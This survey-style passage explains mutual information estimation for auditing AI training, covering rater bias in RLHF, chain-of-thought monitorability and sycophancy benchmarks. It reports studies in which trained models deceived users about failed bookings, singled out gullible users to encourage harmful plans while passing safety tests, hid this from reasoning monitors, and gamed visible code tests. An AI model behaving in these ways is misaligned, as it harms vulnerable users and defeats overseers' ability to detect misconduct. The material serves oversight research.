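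"Mutual Information Neural Estimation" claimed that the sample size its estimator, MINE, needs grows much more slowly than exponentially. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof and found that the corrected result is exponential.

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most 1 bit and a five-point score at most 2.32 bits, so the limit does not prevent measuring dependence on a rater's scores. It matters for long messages and whole conversations, which can share hundreds of bits. Even in those cases, an estimate without a guarantee may be accurate, and assumptions about the data can reduce the sample size required.

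### Tests on known quantities

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared the three families on data with known mutual information. No family was best in every test. In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour estimators were more accurate than variational ones, especially when the true mutual information was high, and needed far less computation. MINE improved little with more data in tests with one-dimensional variables, where one version had an average error of 2.4 bits with 500 samples and 2.0 bits with 10,000.

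MINDE did best where the mutual information and the number of dimensions were both high, but it needed the most data and tended to overestimate with small samples. With 64 dimensions and normally distributed data, its estimate was about 78% of the true value. When Foresti and colleagues transformed each variable to have a uniform distribution, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, the estimate was only 39% of the true value.

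Compressing the data first made some estimates much more accurate. Foresti and colleagues tested pairs of images that had only their subject in common and shared up to 3.3 bits of information. After a network had reduced each image to 16 numbers, MINE, InfoNCE and one of the two nearest-neighbour methods were within 0.05 bits of the true value. The other nearest-neighbour method had an error as large as the true value itself. With 512 numbers per image, MINE and InfoNCE stayed within 0.08 bits, the nearest-neighbour methods ran out of time and MINDE gave no usable result. On raw images of digits whose brightness shared 7.2 bits, MINE was off by 3.3 bits and MINDE by 1.3.

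Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that such compression can work, and neural estimators are reliable, if a few hidden factors account for the dependence, however many dimensions the data have. The number of samples needed then depends on the number of factors. In synthetic tests with 500 dimensions, they obtained reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples. Nobody has established that a rater's reaction to a text depends on so few factors.

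Their protocol includes a check for bias that depends on sample size, in which the analyst repeats the estimate on smaller portions of the data to see whether it drifts. In the example of the 100 raters, the first-order formula gives 0.14 bits for 2,000 ratings and 0.29 for 1,000. A straight line through these values, plotted against 1/N, reaches the correct value of 0 for an unlimited sample. The protocol also supplies confidence intervals, which most neural estimators lack.

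Estimators gave mixed results on text embeddings. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2025) used 4,000 pairs of film reviews and compressed each embedding to 16 numbers. The true mutual information could be computed numerically. The table shows the share of the true value that each estimator found for embeddings from two language models, Llama-3 and BERT.

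| Estimator | Llama-3, stronger dependence | Llama-3, weaker dependence | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 87% | 79% | 95% |
| InfoNCE | 78% | 78% | 94% |
| Generative, one normal distribution | 43% | 48% | 49% |
| Generative, mixture of normal distributions | 96% | 92% | 81% |

The estimator that assumed a single normal distribution underestimated the dependence by more than half each time. Chen and colleagues' own method, the mixture, did worse than the critics on BERT. They suggest that critics do well when the mutual information is low, because true and mismatched pairs are then similar enough to compare.

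### Stable and wrong

Agreement between repeated runs is not enough to make an estimate reliable, because the result can also depend on analysis choices and the computer used. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) investigated why one of their own results had not held up. They had used critics to test whether a model of protein sequences loses information about interactions among three or four mutations faster than about simpler effects. The first run gave a difference of −0.107, but a second run with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017. The sign of the difference also depended on how they formed the mismatched pairs. In one part of the analysis, the same code and seed produced a score of −0.064 on one computer and 0.623 on another.

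They attribute much of the instability to the statistic they had chosen, which divided each final value by the largest of 31 noisy estimates, because the largest of many noisy values is usually too high. A plain difference between averages was much steadier for three of the four critics they tried, but InfoNCE still gave −0.116, 0.041 and 0.091 with three random seeds.

They then hid signals of known strength in artificial data with 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions, using 7,352 training examples. The stronger signal carried 0.85 bits. Estimates from the three steadier critics ranged from 0.10 to 0.27 bits and varied little between seeds, so repeating the estimate would not have revealed the error. A critic that received only the direction containing the signal recovered 93% to 99% of the information on average, so the information was present. This comparison cannot show whether the other critics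 failed because they had to find the direction or because their input had so many dimensions.

When testing for an agent's dependence on an overseer, underestimating the dependence is more dangerous than overestimating it. Shuffling the data does not detect underestimation, because it only shows what an estimator returns when there is no dependence. A developer can instead add a known dependence, for example by making a set share of a model's answers follow the rater's comments, and check that the estimator recovers it.

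### Choosing an estimator

The best choice depends mainly on the form of the overseer's judgements and on whether the developer has access to the model:

| Data | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts or scores with a few possible values | Counting, with shuffled labels for comparison | Too few records per combination |
| A few continuous measurements, such as answer length and reading time | Nearest neighbours | Adding more measurements |
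| Comments or answers as embeddings | Compression, then a critic | Compression or search that misses the dependence |
| Many dimensions with very high mutual information | A generative estimator | Too little data to learn the distribution |
| Outputs of a model whose probabilities the developer can read | Direct calculation from those probabilities | Too few alternative inputs |

In the last method, the developer shows the model several opinions and reads off how likely it is to give each answer. This requires no critic or separate model of the data. For long outputs, sampling error remains because the developer can try only some of the possible inputs.

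### Rewarding informative reasoning

Direct calculation also makes it practical to use mutual information as a training signal. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer can have a second model, called a monitor, check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to write code that passes the visible tests without solving the task. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding a model for mutual information between its reasoning and its output, so that the reasoning stays useful to a monitor.

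Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether the code cheats. Because Y depends only on the output and the prompt:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

No term can be negative, so if the reasoning carries no information about the output beyond what the prompt provides, the left side is 0 and the reasoning carries no information about cheating either. A monitor can therefore learn from the reasoning only if the mutual information is above 0. Anwar and colleagues also prove that reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 I(Y;Z|X)), with the information in nats. At 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

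A model's reasoning can share information with its output without helping a monitor detect cheating, because all of that information may be about other features of the output. Suppose a model chooses at random between two ways of sorting a list and, separately, decides whether to cheat. If its reasoning states only the sorting method, the mutual information between reasoning and output is 1 bit, but a monitor learns nothing about cheating. A real monitor may also misread reasoning that does contain the relevant information, or misjudge what counts as cheating.

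To compute the reward, Anwar and colleagues have the model write 16 pieces of reasoning for each prompt. They compare an output's probability given its own reasoning with its average probability over all 16. If these are 0.8 and 0.1, the output scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Because the average includes the output's own reasoning, it is at least a sixteenth of the first probability, so the score cannot exceed 4 bits, the same limit as InfoNCE with 16 samples. They then adjust for the output's length and cap the reward.

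Anwar and colleagues report that monitors in their experiments were generally more accurate when mutual information was higher. They acknowledge that the reward could in principle lead a model to copy its output into its reasoning, though they did not observe this.

The mutual information can also rise because the model's behaviour has changed, even if its reasoning reveals no more than before. As with the rater who seldom answers 0, the mutual information is low when a model nearly always solves a task the same way, even if it always announces its method. If the model starts to use two methods equally often and still always announces which one it is using, the mutual information rises to 1 bit.

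The same effect can penalise an improvement. Suppose a model cheats on half of its tasks and always admits it. If the model then almost stops cheating, the mutual information between its reasoning and whether it cheats falls from 1 bit to nearly 0. To separate how openly the model reveals cheating from how often it cheats, a developer could test the monitor at each stage of training on a set with a fixed proportion of cheating and honest outputs.

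## Rewards that depend on particular raters

A reward based on human verdicts can depend on who the rater is, what she believes or feels at the time, and what the system can get her to approve. A strict rater gives lower rewards than a lenient one for the same answers. A tired rater may reject an answer she would have approved when rested. A system may learn to hide whatever a rater would object to. These dependences need separate tests, because an analyst has to vary the rater to detect the first, the occasion to detect the second, and the system's behaviour to detect the third.

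### Strict and lenient raters

Suppose half of a company's raters are strict and approve 50% of answers, while the other half are lenient and approve 90% of the same answers. Of all verdicts, 70% are approvals, so a verdict has 0.881 bits of entropy. Given the type of rater, the entropy is 1 bit if she is strict and 0.469 bits if she is lenient, for an average of 0.734 bits. The verdict therefore carries 0.147 bits of information about the type of rater, which is 17% of the verdict's entropy.

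This figure can understate how much the rater matters. Suppose the lenient raters approve everything the strict ones do, plus another 40% of all answers. The type of rater then fully determines the verdict on that 40% and has no effect on the rest. Once the answer is known, the verdict carries on average 0.4 bits about the type of rater. If the company assigns answers to raters at random, the causal strength of the arrow from rater type to verdict is also 0.4 bits.

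Opposite tastes can create synergy, as in the two-coin example. Suppose half the raters approve only short answers, the other half approve only long ones, and the two lengths are equally common. An analyst then learns nothing about a rater's group from a verdict without also knowing the answer's length.

With a single rater, the mutual information between rater and verdict is also zero, because the rater never varies. Yet the reward depends entirely on her, and replacing a strict rater with a lenient one would raise the approval rate from 50% to 90%. The developer can discover this only by asking other people to judge some of the same answers, not by collecting more of her verdicts. A company that hires only lenient raters has the same problem, because its records show only how those raters differ from each other.

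### Calibrating each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured such differences in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored models' answers from 0 to 100. A reward model usually predicts the score of an average rater. Raj adds two numbers for each rater j:

Score = α_j × r + β_j + error

Here r is the reward model's output. The offset β_j reflects how generous the rater is, and the slope α_j is how strongly her scores respond to r.

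Estimates from a handful of ratings are unreliable, so Raj's method moves each one towards the average for all raters. An estimate keeps a share ω of its distance from that average:

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. If τ² is 4 and V is 12, the estimate keeps a quarter of its distance from the average. With nine times as many ratings, V falls to 1.33 and the estimate keeps three quarters.

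Raj fitted these numbers to part of each rater's scores and predicted the rest, for 1,394 raters:

| Calibration | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate, moved towards the average | 23.33 |

The last method reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using a shared slope and offset. If the errors were normally distributed, this reduction would correspond to log₂(25.52/23.33) = 0.13 bits per score that depend on the rater, beyond what the reward model's output explains.

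Nearly all of the improvement came from adjusting for differences in raters' generosity. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Differences in generosity matter much less when raters choose between two answers, because an offset adds the same amount to both. A positive slope changes the size of the gap but not its direction. As expected, the reward model picked the preferred answer in 68.34% of pairs both before and after calibration. Scores could therefore depend heavily on the rater without affecting which answer is chosen. This dependence can still affect training methods that use the size of the reward. Raj reports that in one reinforcement learning test, the uncalibrated reward collapsed as the model drifted from its starting point, while the calibrated reward did not.

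Calibration made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It moves the estimates for people with few ratings furthest towards the average, and Raj warns that these people may come disproportionately from under-represented groups. With three ratings per person, the method did worse than a shared calibration, but with five or more it did better. Recruiting a demographically balanced panel would not solve the problem either, because only gender, of six recorded traits, had a reliable link to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variance.

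The result may not hold for every kind of rating or reward model. A formula predicted the improvement to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets. On MultiPref, where raters choose from ordered categories, it predicted an improvement of 17.96%, but the actual improvement was 0.47%. With reward models trained to score coherence, the method reduced the error by 42% for one base model and increased it by 171% for another.

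### Experts who write their own prompts

Comparing raters is harder when they judge different answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions and receive answers full of jargon. These experts also like such answers more than other users do, so their expertise is a confounder.

Suppose experts prefer a technical answer to a plain one 90% of the time, and other users 30%. If experts write 80% of the prompts that lead to technical answers, those answers win 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the recorded comparisons. Showing the same pairs to randomly chosen people from a population that is half experts would give 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to the records would score the technical answer 1.27 higher than the plain one, instead of 0.41 higher. Assigning prompts at random would remove this error, but the 60%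 average still wouldn't match either group's preferences.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar case with HH-RLHF. In one part of this dataset, people asked for help and judged the answers on helpfulness. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and judged them on harmlessness. The rater's objective therefore always matches the type of prompt. To break this link, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version in which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic judgments, so that every pair of answers was judged on both objectives.

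The experiment varied the share of training cases in which the objective matched the prompt type, from 50% to 100%. All three reward models received the objective as an input. When the two always matched in training, all three models scored just under 55% on mismatched test cases, such as judging the helpfulness of answers to harmful prompts, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on mismatched cases rose as the training data included more of them.

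A reward model with a separate output for each objective did better than one that took the objective as another input. Training the model's internal representation so that nobody could read the objective from it helped further, especially when most cases matched, but no design worked well when all cases matched.

A developer could anticipate this failure by calculating the mutual information between objective and prompt type. It is 1 bit when the two always match, in which case the records contain no example of one without the other. The calculation requires a record of each rater's objective, which the experiment had but developers usually lack. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their preferences.

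Ordinary tests may not reveal that a reward model has learned the wrong criterion. In another experiment, the true reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and the correlation between these qualities varied across training sets:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar new cases | Accuracy where the correlation was negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
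| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

In UltraFeedback, the dataset these cases came from, the correlation is 0.63. A developer who tested only on similar cases would see a drop of less than two points across the whole table.

### Ratings that change between occasions

Calibration also assumes that each rater's standards stay the same. Raj found some support for this, since calibrating on each rater's earlier scores reduced the error on their later scores by 7.55%. A rater's generosity therefore seems to persist, but individual scores can vary a great deal.

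Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that raters' responses often do not reflect genuine preferences. People may answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In the PRISM dataset, they found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had scored, and in 136 the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these, the prompt and answer were identical. One person gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

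Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no preference, 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot, 4 were errors in doing the task, and 1 was a genuine but unsettled view. They selected all 44 because the scores differed, so these cases do not show how often people change their scores. They also report that greetings and other generic content produced only cases of no preference, but this result follows partly from their criteria, which used the content to distinguish the first two categories.

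They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

These inconsistencies did not average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look both consistent and severe, so filtering for consistency may partly select for severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves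 reward models.

They conclude that inconsistency is not a stable trait that can be predicted. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained very little of it. In a model of 2,216 observations from 97 annotators, differences between annotators accounted for about 11% of the variance that these characteristics left unexplained, and differences between harm themes for about 51%. This is good evidence against screening people by background. Finding out whether the same people remain inconsistent over months would require testing them again later.

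To measure this kind of dependence, a developer can ask raters to judge some answers twice and calculate the mutual information between the two verdicts. If approvals and rejections are equally common, a rater who repeats her verdict nine times in ten scores 0.531 bits, and one who answers at random scores 0. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between the two judgments. With so few repeats, the estimate is noisy, and a random rater would score about 0.04 bits on average. A developer also cannot use repeats to detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" while others take it to mean "informative".

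### Strain that raters share

Repeated items may also miss a change that lasts throughout the work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers raters under prolonged strain. Let p₀ be the probability that a rater without such strain prefers answer y to y′, δ the change in that probability under strain, and f the share of verdicts given under strain. The average probability in the data is then:

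p = p₀ + fδ

Suppose p₀ is 0.5, strain adds 0.15, and a fifth of verdicts come from strained raters. Then p is 0.53, and the fitted reward for y exceeds that for y′ by ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. If the base model gives the two answers equally often, then after optimisation with β = 10 the trained model gives y 77% of the time. Yet the mutual information between strain and verdict is only 0.011 bits, which an analyst might dismiss as negligible. If all raters were always under the same strain, it would be 0.

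Correlation between raters' errors does not change the size of the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to estimate. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the shift or the correlation in preference data. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label it for safety, not from people who compare answers. The paper proposes that strained raters come to prefer immediate, unconditional emotional validation, and that models trained on their judgments will show this most when replying to distressed users. It reports no test of either claim.

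Its proposed audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Each model would answer every prompt at least five times, and software would measure features such as how early a reply offers validation. The planned pilot compares three training stages of one open model, Tülu 3 8B. One of those stages used newly generated answers whose preference ratings came from another model, GPT-4o. The pilot can show whether the measurements are reliable and whether they differ between stages, but not whether strain caused a difference. Testing that would require each rater's verdicts and working history, or an experiment that assigned working conditions at random.

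### How much a verdict can carry

Even a consistent rater who is under no strain can convey only part of what she wants. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models her as a channel with two stages. She forms a judgement, H, from what she wants, U, and then expresses that judgement as feedback, Y. Y cannot carry more information about U than either stage transmits. Cao calls this limit the channel's capacity, but calculates it for a given distribution of wants instead of maximising over input distributions.

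Suppose there are M equally likely things she might want, and acting on the wrong one always costs at least L. With capacity C in bits, Fano's inequality gives:

Average loss ≥ L × [1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M]

If there are 1,024 possibilities, L is 1 and her feedback carries 3 bits, the average loss is at least 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Reducing the loss to 0.1 would require at least 8 bits, or at least 17 bits with about a million possibilities.

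The number of labels in the training set does not appear in this formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome the limit. This conclusion assumes that each decision involves a new want, drawn independently of earlier ones, and that the system receives a single piece of feedback about it. With one yes-or-no verdict and 1,024 possibilities, the loss is then at least 0.8. But if what the rater wants stays the same, ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions, answered without error, can identify it exactly. People's tastes do persist to some extent, so feedback can accumulate across decisions, which the model does not allow.

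Cao pairs this lower bound with an upper bound on the loss after training:

Average loss ≤ training loss + √{[K + ln(1/q)] / (2m)}

Here m is the number of labels, q is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and K measures how far training moved the system from a starting distribution. Cao shows that the average K is at most m × C plus other terms, where C is the capacity in nats. Because this ceiling on K grows with m, substituting it into the bound leaves a gap of at least √(C/2), however many labels there are. For a capacity of 1 bit, the gap is 0.59. Above 2.9 bits, it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative.

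The upper bound also requires training cases from the same distribution as the lower bound. It covers the loss people care about only if the training loss correctly represents what they want, given their feedback. To construct such a loss, a developer would need to know how raters' verdicts relate to their wishes, and that relationship is in doubt.

Cao divides the information that a trained system retains from its data into information about what people want, which the feedback channel limits, and information about other features of the feedback, such as raters' habits. Once the system has learned everything the feedback reveals about what people want, further training can reduce the training loss only by fitting these other features. Cao suggests that this may help explain sycophancy, but reports no experiment that tests the idea.

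### Learning which users to mislead

Besides adapting to its raters, a system may gain reward by misleading them or encouraging their mistakes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models simulating users. In each round, the model held conversations, and training made its highly rated replies more likely. The original model behaved well in nearly all situations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

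The study used four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | To encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted to hear it |
| Booking a ticket | To claim success after the booking tool failed, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | To leave out the harms, so that more users took the action |
| Political questions | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

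In the booking example, deception can remove all the information that a user's verdict carries about the outcome. Suppose bookings fail half the time and users approve when, and only when, they believe the booking succeeded. If the assistant is honest, the verdict carries 1 bit about whether the booking went through. An assistant that always claims success, and is believed, gets a positive verdict every time, so the verdict carries 0 bits. A developer could detect this drop by comparing verdicts with records of actual bookings. A causal influence diagram would have shown the risk before training, because it would include a path from the assistant's message through the user's belief to the reward.

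In the therapy-style conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible, by giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other users' backgrounds suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

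Overall approval would barely reveal that a model treats susceptible users differently. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they approve encouragement 90% of the time and cautious advice 30% of the time. Other users approve encouragement 10% of the time and cautious advice 80% of the time. A model that always gives cautious advice gets 79.0% approval. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and gives everyone else cautious advice gets 80.2%, about one point more. Encouraging everyone would get only 11.6%.

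An evaluator who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible users. Because these users are rare, the mutual information between user type and the model's behaviour is only 0.141 bits, even though this is all of the behaviour's entropy. A better test keeps the request the same and randomly assigns one of the two backgrounds with equal probability. The mutual information then rises to 1 bit, which is the capacity of the channel from the user's background to the model's behaviour.

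The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues gave the models a hidden scratchpad, some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, the reasoning justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded, so a monitor looking for a stated plan to deceive could miss the manipulation.

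Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. This filter removes only what the second model detects, so manipulation it misses can still earn reward.

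The study used simulated users, which limits what it can establish about real ones. Williams and colleagues call the risky-advice setup unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and rated the conversation highly. They argue that the broader result matters if even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such a minority, but it doesn't measure how large the minority is among real users or how easily a deployed system could recognise its members.

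## Outputs that follow a user or another agent

An experimenter can test whether a model follows its user by asking the same question several times and changing only the user's stated view. If the answers differ by more than the model's usual randomness, the stated view caused the difference. Records of past conversations can't establish this, because the truth may have led both the user and the model to the same answer. The experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the stated view, so the truth doesn't affect it.

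Language models suit this experiment unusually well. A person would remember having answered the question, but the experimenter can ask a model again with no record of its first answer, and so see how it responds to both opinions.

In the simplest test, the user states a wrong opinion and the experimenter counts how often the model agrees. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Truth Is Overridden* with seven small open models and multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. In each prompt, the user claimed to believe one of the three wrong options. The models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

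These are agreement rates, so they overstate the effect of the opinion. With no opinion in the prompt, a model that answers 40% of questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly would pick any given wrong option 20% of the time, so 63.7% agreement would mean a shift of about 44 percentage points.

### When agreeing is correct

A shift toward the user's view may be sensible. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to the first of two answers, and a user who is right 80% of the time on such questions prefers the second. The odds for the first answer fall from 7:3 to 7:12, a probability of 37%, so a model that reasons correctly should change its answer. An experiment that varies the user's opinion shows that the model responds to it, but not whether it responds too much.

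Wang and colleagues' other main result counts against this defence for the models they tested. Each model's agreement rate varied by no more than 4.4% whether users introduced themselves as beginners, professors of the subject, or something in between. A model that treated opinions as evidence should agree with the professors more often. Wording had a larger effect, with agreement 13.6% higher on average when the user said "I believe" than when the prompt attributed the same belief to someone else.

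Three papers each present a measure that deals with the objection in a different way: *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) and *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026).

| Measure | What varies | Score | Models | Reply to the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIL | No opinion, a third party's or the user's | Change in log odds, and distance from a Bayesian answer | Six, from Llama 3.2 1B to Claude Haiku 4.5 | Subtract the shift that a third party's opinion causes |
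| SWAY | A nudge toward an answer or away from it | Log of the ratio of two answer rates | Six, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3 | Add no facts or arguments |
| Pander Score | How strongly the user seems to believe a claim | Slope of the model's expressed belief on the user's | 18, from eight developers | Use claims on which users have little to add |

### BASIL and the third party

Atwell and colleagues ask a model how likely an outcome is, given some evidence. One version of the prompt contains no opinion, a second says that a named person predicts the outcome, and a third says that the user does. The score is the change in log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability the model states.

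Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% when it sees no opinion, 70% when it sees a third party's prediction, and 75% when the same prediction comes from the user. The total shift in log-odds is ln 3 − ln 1.5 = 0.69. The third party's prediction accounts for 0.44 of this, and the other 0.25 is the extra weight the model gives the prediction because it comes from the user.

The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The table shows results for four of the models:

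| Model | Total shift | Third party | User, beyond third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | −0.04 | 1.16 |

The published parts do not quite add up to the total for the last two models. About four fifths of GPT-4o-mini's shift also occurred when a third party made the prediction. An experimenter who compared only the first and last versions of the prompt would have counted the whole shift as deference to the user.

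The control assumes that the user and the third party are equally well informed. But a model might reasonably trust a user more than a stranger about the user's own negotiation, and then the last column would overstate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues suspect that mentioning a single outside opinion hints at what the user thinks. If so, the third-party column may include some deference to the user, and the last column could understate sycophancy.

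They also compare the model's answer with the one that follows from its own stated beliefs. The model gives its probability for the outcome X before seeing the evidence E, and says how likely E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the reference answer:

P*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)(1 − P(X))]

If these probabilities are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, the reference is 0.24/0.36 = 67%. In the example above, the model's error is 7 points with no opinion and 8 points after the user's prediction.

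This reference leaves out the user's opinion, so it can't show how much weight that opinion deserves. It counts any movement past 67% as extra error, however much the user knows. Atwell and colleagues also report that sycophancy increased the error when the model's estimate was already too high and the user's opinion raised it further, but this is true by definition. For GPT-4o-mini, the increase in these cases nearly cancelled out the decrease in cases where its estimate was too low.

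Their attempt to train away sycophancy shows why all three columns matter. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers reduced the extra shift for the user from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift for a third party rose from −0.04 to 0.66, and the total fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. The model learned to treat users and third parties alike, partly by following third parties more.

### SWAY and opposite nudges

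Bhalla and Gligorić append a sentence that nudges the model toward an answer, such as "It is certainly the case", or the same sentence with "not" added. With "yes" as the reference answer, the score is:

S = log₁₀ { [P(yes | nudged toward yes) + τ] / [P(yes | nudged away) + τ] }

The constant τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the nudges make no difference overall, and a score of 1 means the model answers yes ten times as often when nudged toward yes.

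The tests used 500 prompts of each of three kinds: moral judgements of personal conflicts posted on Reddit, choices between two answers to a question, and yes-or-no debate questions. On the moral judgements, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which correspond to factors of about 1.3 and 3.3. On the debate questions, Gemma 3 4B scored highest, at 0.66, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.06 because it tended to move away from views the user stated with certainty. Models generally shifted more when the user sounded more certain.

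The score is unreliable when one of the probabilities it compares is near zero. If an experimenter tosses a coin to choose the rater's opinion in the running example, the truth-following model scores 0, the noisily deferential model 0.95 and the deferential model 6.0. The 6.0 comes entirely from the choice of τ. τ also inflates Mistral's peak score of 5.97 on choices between answers. With 500 prompts, a score above 2.7 is possible only if the model never chose the reference answer when nudged away from it. Setting τ to 0.001 would have lowered the peak to about 3.

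The score also depends on which answer is the reference. The cautious model, which answers 1 only when the truth and the opinion are both 1, scores 5.7 with 1 as the reference and 0.30 with 0 as the reference. The mutual information between the random opinion and the model's answer is 0.311 bits either way. Because the formula uses proportions over many prompts, a model that always follows the user on half the questions and always contradicts her on the rest can score 0.

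A confident statement is evidence if confident people are right more often, so Bhalla and Gligorić go too far when they argue that a nudge contains no new fact or argument and any shift must be a response to social pressure. But the nudge gives no information about who the user is or how she knows, so it should rarely justify a large shift. The strongest nudges were also commands, such as "Consider that it's certainly A". A model may treat these as instructions to obey, and the score does not separate obedience from a change of judgement.

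Telling models not to be sycophantic worked unreliably on the debate questions and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. It worked better to prompt the model to consider what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, which amounts to running the experiment in its own reasoning. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score for the most certain nudges from 1.40 to 0.02. In a separate check with this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to explicit evidence.

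### The Pander Score

Users often express belief by degrees, and so do models. Botas and colleagues took 349 claims, such as one about whether daily social media use harms adolescents' mental health, and had two language models write 32 prompts about each, from sceptical to credulous. The same two models then judged how strongly each prompt and each response supported the claim. They did this by estimating what a speaker would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. For each claim, Botas and colleagues fit a line:

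ln[c/(1 − c)] = α + β ln[v/(1 − v)] + error

Here v is the belief the user's prompt expresses and c is the belief the response expresses. The intercept α reflects how plausible the model finds the claim in general, and the slope β reflects how much the model follows the user. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100.

The table gives scores for six flagship models as of August 2026. In conversational prompts, the user asks about the claim. In instructional prompts, the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted.

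| Model | Conversation | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

A score of 28 means that if the user's apparent belief rises from 20% to 80%, the model's expressed belief might rise from 40% to 60%. With a score of 70, it would rise from 27% to 73%.

All 18 models scored higher on instructions. Botas and colleagues kept only instructions where the truth of the claim clearly mattered, because writing a one-sided speech on request is harmless. In one of their examples, a doctor says that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report in favour of discharge. A good response would raise any doubts about the symptoms, which it could do without refusing the task.

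A model that shifts toward a user's view may be updating rationally on the user's evidence. To address this objection, the study chose claims on which users were unlikely to have evidence that a model lacks. It used prompts written without new evidence and discarded any in which a judge found some. Even without arguments, the fact that someone believes a claim can be evidence for it. GLM-5.2's shift in conversation would be justified if users were right about 60% of the time for reasons the model did not already know, which seems high for an anonymous user and a much-discussed public question. Its shift under instruction would require them to be right 73% of the time.

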